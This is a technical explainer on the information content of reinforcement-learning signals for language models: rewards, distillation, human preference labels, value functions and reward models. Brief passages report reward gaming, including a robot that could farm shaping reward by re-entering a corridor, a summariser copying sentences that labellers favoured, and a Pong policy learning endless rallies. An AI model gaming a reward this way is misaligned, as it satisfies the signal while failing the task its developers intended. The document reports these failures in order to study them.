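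A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, when the pass rate is 1/2, and less at any other rate. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 gets about a hundredth of a bit from each 10,000-token attempt, and a model that never succeeds gets none. This is why language models need pretraining before reinforcement learning can improve them much.

Yet reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at maths and programming. One explanation is that the few bits in a reward are almost entirely about the task. A model that learns to predict a worked solution has to learn both the algebra and whether the writer prefers "so" or "therefore". Both count as information, and the text doesn't show which matters. Morris and colleagues argue that rewards do, because over many attempts the features that lead to right answers go together with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant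 features cancel out. This would explain why 13 numbers were enough for reinforcement learning but not for supervised training.

Ord's figure is the most information of any kind that a model can receive for a given amount of computing, whereas the reply concerns how much of that information helps with one particular task. A model can receive very few bits per token and still improve quickly at maths if it needs only a few bits to do so.

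The positions are compatible, because Ord doesn't deny that reinforcement learning can produce large gains, and his opponents don't claim that it could replace pretraining. Ord accepts that his figures are ceilings and that much of the text on the internet has little value. He expects reinforcement learning to produce great skill in the areas that developers train on, and fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. He supports this hypothesis mainly with older game-playing programs that learned one game superbly but transferred little of that skill to others. It is fair to call reinforcement learning "inefficient" as a way to acquire broad knowledge, but misleading when the goal is a narrow skill that the model almost has already.

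### What the bound leaves out

Schulman applies the limit of 1 bit per episode to policy gradient methods, not to all reinforcement learning. When an agent runs a program, for example, it uses the output to choose its next action, but a policy gradient method trains it only on the final reward. Methods that also train the agent to predict what it will observe could learn far more from the same episode.

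Rewards for individual steps can raise the limit too. If each of T tokens gets its own right-or-wrong reward, an episode can carry up to T bits, as *sft v rl* shows. But more rewards don't always mean more information. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of adding the same constant to every reward. A learner that got zero at most steps now gets a nonzero reward at those steps, but the best policy is the same and no easier to find.

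#### Written feedback

A failed unit test often comes with an error message, and a person who rejects an answer can explain why. This feedback can carry much more than 1 bit of information, but a policy gradient method that uses only the reward ignores it.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to turn such feedback into a signal for each token. If the model writes a program that crashes because of a division by zero, the method shows it the error message and recomputes the probability of each token in the original program. A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.15 after the message gets an advantage of log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. Tokens unrelated to the error keep roughly the same probability and get an advantage near zero.

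On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The final scores were based on the tests used in training and about as many new ones, so they probably overstate how well either method would do on new problems.

The gain could have come from the extra information in the feedback or from assigning credit to individual tokens. To separate the two, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into a single number for the whole answer, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped on its own. The version with separate token advantages did even better.

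They also tried the method on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether a result was right or wrong. The model saw one of its own successful attempts in place of an error message. It averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Both methods received the same kind of information from outside, so the gain presumably came from using it better.

The method depends on a model that can interpret the feedback. It did worse than GRPO when used with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. An error message may contain the same information for any model, but a weak model can't use it to make useful corrections.

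When a model receives a critique and tries again, ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mostly improves the second, but users usually want a good first answer. One method from Song and colleagues trains the model to give its improved second answer on the first attempt. Another trains it to predict the critique, a way of learning from observations. Both did better than GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

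*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) describes a way to get a dense signal from a right-or-wrong reward alone. A version of the model trained to revise answers sees whether an answer was right and assigns a score to each token. In wrong answers, the large scores fall on a few tokens near the mistake. The reward carries at most 1 bit, so the rest of the information has to come from the reviser and its training.

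#### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's, so a token that the teacher would rarely have written becomes less likely. Older forms of distillation train the student on texts written by the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves the student with little practice in the situations its own mistakes create.

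Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article by Kevin Lu, describes a student model answering a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question only as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave low scores to the tokens that began this line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier tokens. A right-or-wrong reward would have marked the answer wrong without showing where the mistake began.

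Lu also cites results from Qwen3's developers. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, presumably not counting the hours spent training the teacher.

On-policy distillation doesn't need a task reward. In a July 2026 experiment with a Qwen3.5 model, LMSYS (2026) used it without one, and the student learned its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly while keeping its performance. A student can pick up bad habits the same way. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is unclear when scoring every token helps and when it does harm.

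In his most direct comparison, Lu first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with reinforcement learning, which took 70 updates. He then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original, which caught up in fewer than 10 updates and with 50 to 100 times less computing. In another run, the student trained on a single maths problem and came close to the teacher's AIME score after 5,120 attempts at it.

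The student's speed supports Ord's point that sparse rewards transmit a skill slowly. But the student could learn so quickly only because reinforcement learning had already found the skill. The teacher's scores carry far more bits per answer than a reward does, and those bits describe how the teacher writes. By the data processing inequality, they can't contain more information about the original reward function than the teacher learned from its own training.

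## Human labels: demonstrations, comparisons and ratings

A reward rule needs a definition of success that a program can apply. Chess has one, but nobody has written a reliable one for a helpful reply or a good summary, even though most people can recognise both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition would often reward behaviour that doesn't produce scrambled eggs. In cases like this, developers ask people for labels.

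### What each kind of label can convey

A demonstration shows the policy how to do the task, as the human games did for AlphaGo. It carries by far more information than a comparison or a rating. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, a 40-token summary carries about 120 bits, but many of those bits only concern the choice of words, as with worked solutions to maths problems. People also can't demonstrate some tasks, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own.

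A policy that learns from judgements can outperform the people who wrote the demonstrations. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts that the posters had summarised themselves. A small model trained on comparisons wrote summaries that people preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explains part but not all of their advantage.

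A class label puts an output into a category, such as "contains violent content". Class labels can mislead if people made them for another purpose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained two versions of a model to continue stories in a happy tone, one against a classifier trained on Amazon reviews and the other on 5,000 choices that people made between continuations. Labellers preferred the second version's text in 77% of cases, presumably because a happy story has little in common with a positive product review.

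A rating can show how good an output is, which a comparison can't. But Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and abandoned them. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy improved and they got used to better text. If most scores are 7 or 8, a careless labeller can also pass quality checks by always choosing one of those. Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing outputs than when scoring them.

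| Label | Most it can carry | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of 40 tokens | about 120 bits | which of its features matter |
| Yes-or-no class label | 1 bit | everything outside the category |
| Comparison of two outputs | 1 bit | how much better one is, and whether either is good |
| Choice of the best of four | 2 bits | the order of the other three |
| Ranking of nine outputs | 18.5 bits | the size of the gaps |
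| Rating from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits | whether two people mean the same by a 7 |

### The Bradley-Terry model

To train a policy on comparisons, one has to turn them into rewards. The usual method is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

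If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A to B is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same result. If C has a score of 0, people should also prefer B to C 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and a difference of 1 in r corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

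In this model, people almost always choose the better output when it is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought that unrealistic, since anyone can press the wrong button. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the predicted probability of either choice to 95%.

### From 900 comparisons to hundreds of thousands

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. One of the researchers watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better clip in each pair. A network learned to predict these choices, and the policy trained on its predictions. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. If every answer named one of the two clips, the researcher supplied at most 900 bits, or about 113 bytes.

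A programmer can write a reward rule for a backflip, and *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-coded one as a baseline. Human labels remove the need to work out how to describe a backflip in numbers, because a labeller only has to recognise one.

In the standard versions of some robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which gives the policy a hidden training signal about the goal, separate from the human labels. The researchers also had to remove these early endings so that the policy could learn the goal only from the labels.

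In the racing game Enduro, comparisons worked better than the game's own score. A policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores. The labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from much earlier.

Language tasks needed more labels. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 for the style of story continuations and up to 60,000 for summaries. For each label, a person chose the best of four texts. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 comparisons of summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for about 33,000.

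Each ranking for InstructGPT covered four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. With one ranking per prompt, that makes between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because ranking A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The 36 pairs from nine answers therefore carry at most 18.5 bits of information.

### What disagreement costs

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To turn this into bits, suppose that every pair has a right answer, that either output is equally likely to be the better one, and that each labeller is right with probability q, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

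q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726

This gives q ≈ 0.836. The entropy formula for two outcomes then gives about 0.64 bits of remaining uncertainty after one label, so a comparison carries about 0.36 bits instead of 1. Labellers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed 72% of the time, which gives about 0.35 bits per comparison. On these assumptions, the study's 64,832 comparisons would contain about 22,000 bits in total, or less than 3 kilobytes.

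A four-way choice loses even more information. Ziegler and colleagues found that two labellers picked the same text 38% of the time when choosing a happy continuation and 46% of the time when choosing a Reddit summary. Random guesses would agree 25% of the time. If wrong choices are spread evenly over the other three texts, each choice carries about 0.3 bits for continuations and 0.5 bits for summaries, out of a possible 2.

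Asking several people about the same pair reduces noise, but it provides less information than using the same number of labels on different pairs. At the accuracy of InstructGPT's labellers, three independent labels on one pair carry about 0.7 bits in total, while three labels on three different pairs carry almost 1.1 bits. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeller, to limit costs.

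The assumption of independent errors fits one set of results fairly well. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If labellers and researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, agreement would have risen to about 78%. But this check can't detect errors that labellers and researchers share.

Errors that labellers share can be serious. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. More labels from the same people would only have confirmed the preference for copying. InstructGPT similarly hedged too much in some answers, and Ouyang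 and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

Some disagreement comes from differing views rather than error. If two people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, both may be reporting their own view accurately, and then q has no clear meaning. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their data reflects a particular group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Most pairs have only one label, so the dataset doesn't show where these people would have disagreed. High agreement doesn't prove quality. A separate group of labellers, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

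Combined preferences can also form a cycle, even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose Anna ranks three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three summaries the same score and predict an even split for every pair.

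### When the order is not enough

Comparisons would have a further weakness even if labellers never made mistakes. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited, perfectly accurate comparisons of any outputs the training method selects. It also assumes that the pretrained model has a fixed set of strategies and that training only changes which one it uses for which request. There are far more requests than the model can tell apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

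One of their examples has three strategies and three requests that the model can't tell apart. Case 1 below is this example with numbers, and Case 2 differs only in the value of strategy C.

| Request | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C, case 1 | Strategy C, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

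In both cases, a perfect labeller ranks the strategies A, C, B for requests 1 and 2 and B, C, A for request 3. The comparisons are therefore identical, however many the labeller makes, so no training method can use them to distinguish the two cases, even though C is the best strategy in case 1 and the worst in case 2.

The standard way of training on comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three strategies, the one ranked first for a request gets two points and the one ranked second gets one. A gets 4 points in total, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so the method picks A even in case 1. If the model could tell the requests apart, the rankings would be enough, because it could use A for the first two requests and B for the third.

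Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, there are values for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real tasks come close to it.

They argue that reasoning is one such task. A model that stops to check its work and backtracks does well across many problems, but on any single easy problem the checking looks like wasted effort. For each of 50 questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as the labeller. It usually preferred the answer without backtracking. This result is only suggestive, because the labeller was a language model. The test also used only correct answers, which left out the problems where backtracking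 determines whether the answer is right. On those problems, a labeller should prefer the answer with backtracking.

Noise in people's choices can help tell the two cases apart, given enough labels. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the values in the table as scores, they prefer A to C on request 1 about 52% of the time in case 1 and 71% in case 2. This works only if the noise follows the formula. Zhao and colleagues show that the problem returns if the probability of choosing A is r(A) / (r(A) + r(B)), without the exponentials. Choices then depend only on the ratios of the values, so one can't tell from them whether one request matters ten times as much as another.

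Other kinds of label avoid the problem more directly. In the example, a single accurate rating of strategy C would be enough. In theory, a few ratings are enough in general, because the number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Labellers could also flag very bad answers or mark how strongly they prefer one output. *Rethinking Information Structures in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordinary comparison as a rounded version of the difference between two scores, so an option such as "much better" restores some of the information lost in rounding.

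Labellers could also call a tie unless one output is clearly better. In case 1, C would then tie for first place on every request. This suits tasks where an output only needs to be good enough. Ratings are more widely useful, but their scales drift, which led Ziegler and colleagues to abandon them.

### Labels on the policy's current outputs

As a policy improves, it starts to produce outputs unlike those people labelled at the beginning. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether this matters by training summarisation models with 60,000 labels in two ways. In the offline version, people labelled only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they kept labelling the current policy's outputs during training, and the researchers regularly retrained the reward model on all the labels.

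Labellers preferred the online version's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the results table, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The two versions did equally well on story continuations, where 5,000 labels were enough. The summary results are less certain because training runs varied a lot and the team couldn't afford to repeat them. On Reddit posts, labellers even preferred an online model trained with 30,000 labels to the one trained with 60,000.

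Christiano and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, since they averaged several runs and used simulated labels without human error. When all the labels came from the start of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

A label on a new output can add information that the old labels don't contain. If the old labels don't settle which of two new summaries people will prefer, learning the answer can add up to 1 bit. Going through the old labels again adds no information, because their answers are already known. A second pass may help a network learn more from them, but it can also do harm. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model tended to overfit after a single pass, fitting the labelled examples at the expense of new ones.

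Some new labels are more informative than others. To find informative pairs to label, Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on the same comparisons and asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Collecting labels during training also makes their quality harder to check. By the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers could already have influenced the reward model. They blamed collecting labels this way for their failure to notice the preference for copying, and recommended alternating between collecting large batches of labels and training. Stiennon and colleagues did this for their summaries. InstructGPT's developers could also repeat this cycle, but most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations.

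## Value functions: learned predictions of future reward

The result of a chess game arrives after the last move, and a human label usually applies to a whole answer. Neither shows which steps helped. A value function gives the learner an estimate at every step by predicting how much reward the policy will go on to collect. For a given policy, the value of a state s is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s]

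Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow s, and E is the average over the ways the policy might continue. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually uses γ = 1, as do the examples below. If a policy would complete a half-written maths solution correctly 30% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1, the value of that half-written solution is 0.3.

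The advantage of an action a is the difference it makes:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. If a particular next line raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 50%, its advantage is 0.2.

### Learning from results or from later predictions

Suppose a robot carries a parcel from the hall through the corridor to the kitchen and gets a reward of 1 for delivering it there. The values of all three rooms start at 0, and each update moves a value halfway towards a target:

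V(s) ← V(s) + 0.5 · (target − V(s))

The simplest target is the total reward that the robot actually collected after leaving that room, known as a Monte Carlo target. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses r + V(s′), the reward for the latest move plus the current prediction for the next room, s′. Learning from one's own predictions in this way is known as bootstrapping. These are the values after three successful runs:

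| Run | Monte Carlo, every room | TD, hall | TD, corridor | TD, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In run 3, for example, the corridor's target is 0.75, the kitchen's value from run 2, so the corridor's value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. TD learning is slower here because the reward's effect spreads back only one room per run, but it can combine information from different runs.

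### A route that no run followed

Suppose the robot starts again and makes only two runs. In the first, it goes from the hall to the corridor, takes the wrong door into the cellar and earns a reward of 0. In the second, it starts in the garage, enters the same corridor, takes the kitchen door and earns 1. From the hall, it could also leave the parcel with a neighbour, which always earns 0.3.

If the robot judges each choice by its actual results, it should choose the neighbour, because its only trip from the hall into the corridor earned nothing. TD learning, repeated on the two runs until the values settle, gives the corridor a value of 0.5, the average of its two outcomes. Entering the corridor from the hall is then also worth 0.5, which is more than the neighbour is worth.

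Q-learning does better still. It is a TD method that stores a value for each action and assumes the robot will take the best action next. It gives the kitchen door a value of 1 and the cellar door a value of 0, so entering the corridor is worth 1. The robot will now go from the hall through the corridor to the kitchen, although it has never made that trip.

The learner worked all of this out from two rewards and the record of which room led to which. If the second run had earned 0, the new route would have a value of 0. The value function let the learner apply the second run's result to a decision it faced only in the first. Schulman's limit on the information in each episode of policy gradient training still holds, because the value function's predictions come from rewards the learner has already received.

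Joining the runs is valid only if the corridor is the same state in both. If the kitchen door is locked and the robot can pick up the key only in the garage, the new route fails. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so two answers that have diverged never reach the same state again. A network can still combine experience from different answers by giving similar values to similar unfinished ones, but those answers may be only superficially similar.

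### Baselines reduce noise without moving the target

A policy gradient method multiplies the reward by ∇ log π(a | s), the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. It can first subtract a baseline b(s), such as the value of the state. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the baseline's contribution averages to zero:

E[b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s)] = b(s) · Σ π(a | s) · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

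= b(s) · ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all actions, whose probabilities always add up to 1.

For example, suppose a policy with a single weight chooses between two actions with equal probability. The direction is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second, and the rewards are 101 and 100. Without a baseline, the update is +50.5 or −50, which averages 0.25. With the state's true value of 100.5 as the baseline, the update is +0.25 for either action. A badly wrong baseline of 200 gives −49.5 or +50, and the average is still 0.25. An inaccurate baseline therefore makes training noisier but doesn't change what the policy is learning to do.

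The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the chosen action, but the baseline can use information that the policy doesn't have. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) showed this with Sudoku. The policy received only the puzzle, while the value function also received the solved grid. This value function did better than both a group average and an ordinary value function. The ordinary one did worst, probably because predicting success from a partly filled grid almost requires solving it.

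Better predictions don't always produce a better policy. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave a value function the reference answers to maths problems. At the last token of an answer, its predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for a value function without the reference answers. Near the start of an answer, the two predicted rewards about equally well. The resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 percentage points in accuracy.

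GRPO's group average reward is also a baseline. A baseline should not depend on the answer it is compared with, but the group average does slightly, because it includes that answer's reward. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, this only makes the average update smaller, by one eighth in a group of eight.

### When a wrong prediction does bias training

The baseline proof doesn't cover bootstrapping, since the prediction for the next state depends on the chosen action. If the corridor's true value is 0.2 but the value function puts it at 0.8, the robot will prefer the corridor to the neighbour's certain 0.3. Averaging over more trips doesn't help unless the value function improves.

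Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) lets developers choose how much to bootstrap. It starts from the TD error at each step t and adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1 and no discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the actual reward minus V(sₜ), so V(sₜ) acts as an ordinary baseline. With λ = 0, the estimate depends on the next prediction. Lower values of λ usually give less noise and more bias.

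The choice of λ needs more care when answers are long. *VAPO* (2025), which describes a training method from ByteDance, notes that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the final reward therefore has almost no influence on a token 100 places earlier, and that token's advantage depends on the value function's predictions instead. But a little bootstrapping can help. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got higher rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1.

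A bootstrapped value function can also look accurate when it isn't. In an experiment in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), the value function soon matched its targets almost perfectly, but the policy's training remained unstable. The targets contained the value function's own earlier predictions, so matching them was weak evidence of accuracy. Training the value function on the final rewards, rather than on these targets, made the policy more stable.

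*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes freezing a value function trained on maths and using its predictions as the only reward for training a policy. In one version, the policy first outperformed one trained on real rewards, but then lost the gain.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Designers sometimes add rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. This can go wrong. If the robot earns 0.3 every time it enters the corridor, it can collect more by walking in and out than by delivering the parcel. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, credits Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ, and moving from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

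F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potentials be 0.2 for the hall, 0.5 for the corridor, 0.8 for the kitchen and 0 once the run is over. Entering the corridor from the hall now earns 0.3, and going back earns −0.3. A successful run earns 0.3 + 0.3 + (1 − 0.8) = 0.8, and a run that ends in the cellar earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Both totals are 0.2 lower than without shaping.

In general, the extra rewards in a run that starts in s₀ add up to −Φ(s₀), because every other potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The policy can't change that sum, so the best policy stays the best even if the potentials are badly chosen. Shaping can therefore give the learner earlier feedback on its progress without changing its goal.

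If the potential is the value function, the shaped reward r + γV(s′) − V(s) is the TD error δ. This is why errors in the value function are harmless only at λ = 1, where the intermediate predictions cancel in the discounted sum of TD errors. A smaller λ shrinks the later terms, so the predictions no longer cancel.

Wiewiora proved that giving a Q-learner shaping rewards leads to the same updates as raising its initial action values by Φ(s). A potential is therefore equivalent to a set of initial guesses about those values. However, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in a grid-world experiment that even a perfect potential sped up learning only when the initial action values were suitable.

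### Language models with and without a value function

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method for training language models on rewards, uses a value function that is typically a second copy of the language model. GRPO replaced this network with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. This saves memory and avoids the errors of a badly trained value function, but it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Unlocking the Critic* lists several recent reasoning models trained without a value network.

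VAPO reintroduced the value function. On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60% with VAPO, 50% with DAPO (an improved variant of GRPO), 47% with GRPO and 5% with plain PPO. VAPO first trains the value function on answers from a fixed policy. Without that step, its score fell to 11%. Plain PPO instead starts the value function from a reward model, which was trained to score finished answers and tends to underrate unfinished ones.

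VAPO's lead over DAPO comes only partly from the value function. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, and it scored 54% without this addition.

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in a more controlled way, giving both the same training objective and varying the number of attempts per update. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. With light bootstrapping, the final reward had a weight of at least about 14% for every token in a long answer, but with heavy bootstrapping the weight could fall below 0.01%. The table shows average test scores in percent for a 3-billion-parameter model on maths and a 4-billion-parameter agent on command-line tasks.

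| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, light bootstrapping | PPO, heavy bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 46.3 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 46.9 |
| Command line | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | not tested |
| Command line | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | not tested |
| Command line | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | not tested |

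The pattern fits the theory. A value function helps most when there are few attempts and the updates are noisy. More attempts average out the noise but don't remove bias, so GRPO catches up and heavily bootstrapped PPO falls behind.

The amount of computing a value function requires also matters. On command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of initial training for the value function, which several runs shared, but PPO would still have used less computing with all 50 included. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less computing. The command-line results are less certain because Wei and colleagues trained only one model per setting. They also gave their value functions the reference solutions or grading tests.

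A value can be estimated without a network. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Gao, 2025) describes a method that samples several answers to each problem before training and calculates one value per problem from their rewards. Each policy update then requires only one new answer per problem. On GSM8K, the method was about as accurate as PPO and GRPO and took roughly half as long as GRPO. The method can't give different credit to different steps because each problem has only one value.

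A value function is most attractive when a learner gets only one attempt at each task, because there is no group of attempts to average. Qi and colleagues used one answer per problem and matched or beat a group-based method that used 16 per problem, with the same total number of answers. Their comparison didn't count the resources used to train the value function. For agents, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on single attempts requires a good value function that has been trained extensively beforehand. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) disputes this, with a method that trains large models on single attempts without a value function or a group.

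## Reward models trained on human labels

A value function learns from rewards that the policy has already collected. When the goal is an answer that people like, no rule supplies those rewards, and a policy may produce millions of outputs during training, far more than people could rate. Developers therefore train a reward model on a limited set of human labels and use it to score the outputs that people haven't rated.

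### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model, already trained on demonstrations, with a final layer that produces a single score r. In the standard training method, which Miao, Zhang and colleagues describe in *InfoRM*, the network scores the preferred output w and the rejected output l of each labelled pair, and training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

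The σ term is the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeller's choice, and logarithms in this section are natural. The loss is 0.31 if r(w) = 2 and r(l) = 1, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped. Each update raises r(w) and lowers r(l), and the changes are larger when the model had given the labeller's choice a low probability.

Once trained, the reward model rates far more outputs than people did. In simulations for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used labels from a large language model. They trained reward models on as few as 600 comparisons and used each one to score about a million responses, or up to roughly 1,750 for every label.

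### What the labels settle

A comparison records which of two outputs a labeller preferred for one prompt. Many scoring functions fit any set of comparisons, and they can disagree about every other output. The pretrained model strongly influences which of these functions training produces.

A reward model works well on outputs close to the labelled ones. Suppose labellers usually preferred summaries that mention the question a Reddit poster was asking. A summary of a new post also mentions the poster's question, but in words that appear in none of the labelled summaries. Pretraining has taught the network to recognise a question however somebody phrases it, so the preference it learned from the labels still applies, and its score is probably a good guess at how labellers would judge the summary.

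A reward model may be given an answer ten times longer than any labelled one. If longer answers were usually better in the labelled data, the labels fit both "longer is better" and "more informative is better". The two rules agree on ordinary answers but disagree on this one, and the labels don't show which rule is right.

Single-word answers are presumably another such case, since most preference data consists of longer replies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but from different base models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of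 base model explained about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words. The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already showed a similar split in the probabilities they gave to words about relationships and about personal achievement. Changing the pretrained model while keeping the labels fixed changed the scores in a matching direction, so by the test for sources, pretraining supplied part of what looks like a human standard.

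In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much less accurate reward models are on unfamiliar outputs. They trained one reward model on pairs of answers written by the policy and another on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. On the policy's answers, the first ranked 66.0% of pairs correctly and the second 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. On UltraFeedback's answers, the first ranked 63.0% correctly and the second 76.2%. The model trained on the other source was therefore about 7 points less accurate on the policy's answers and 13 points less accurate on UltraFeedback's.

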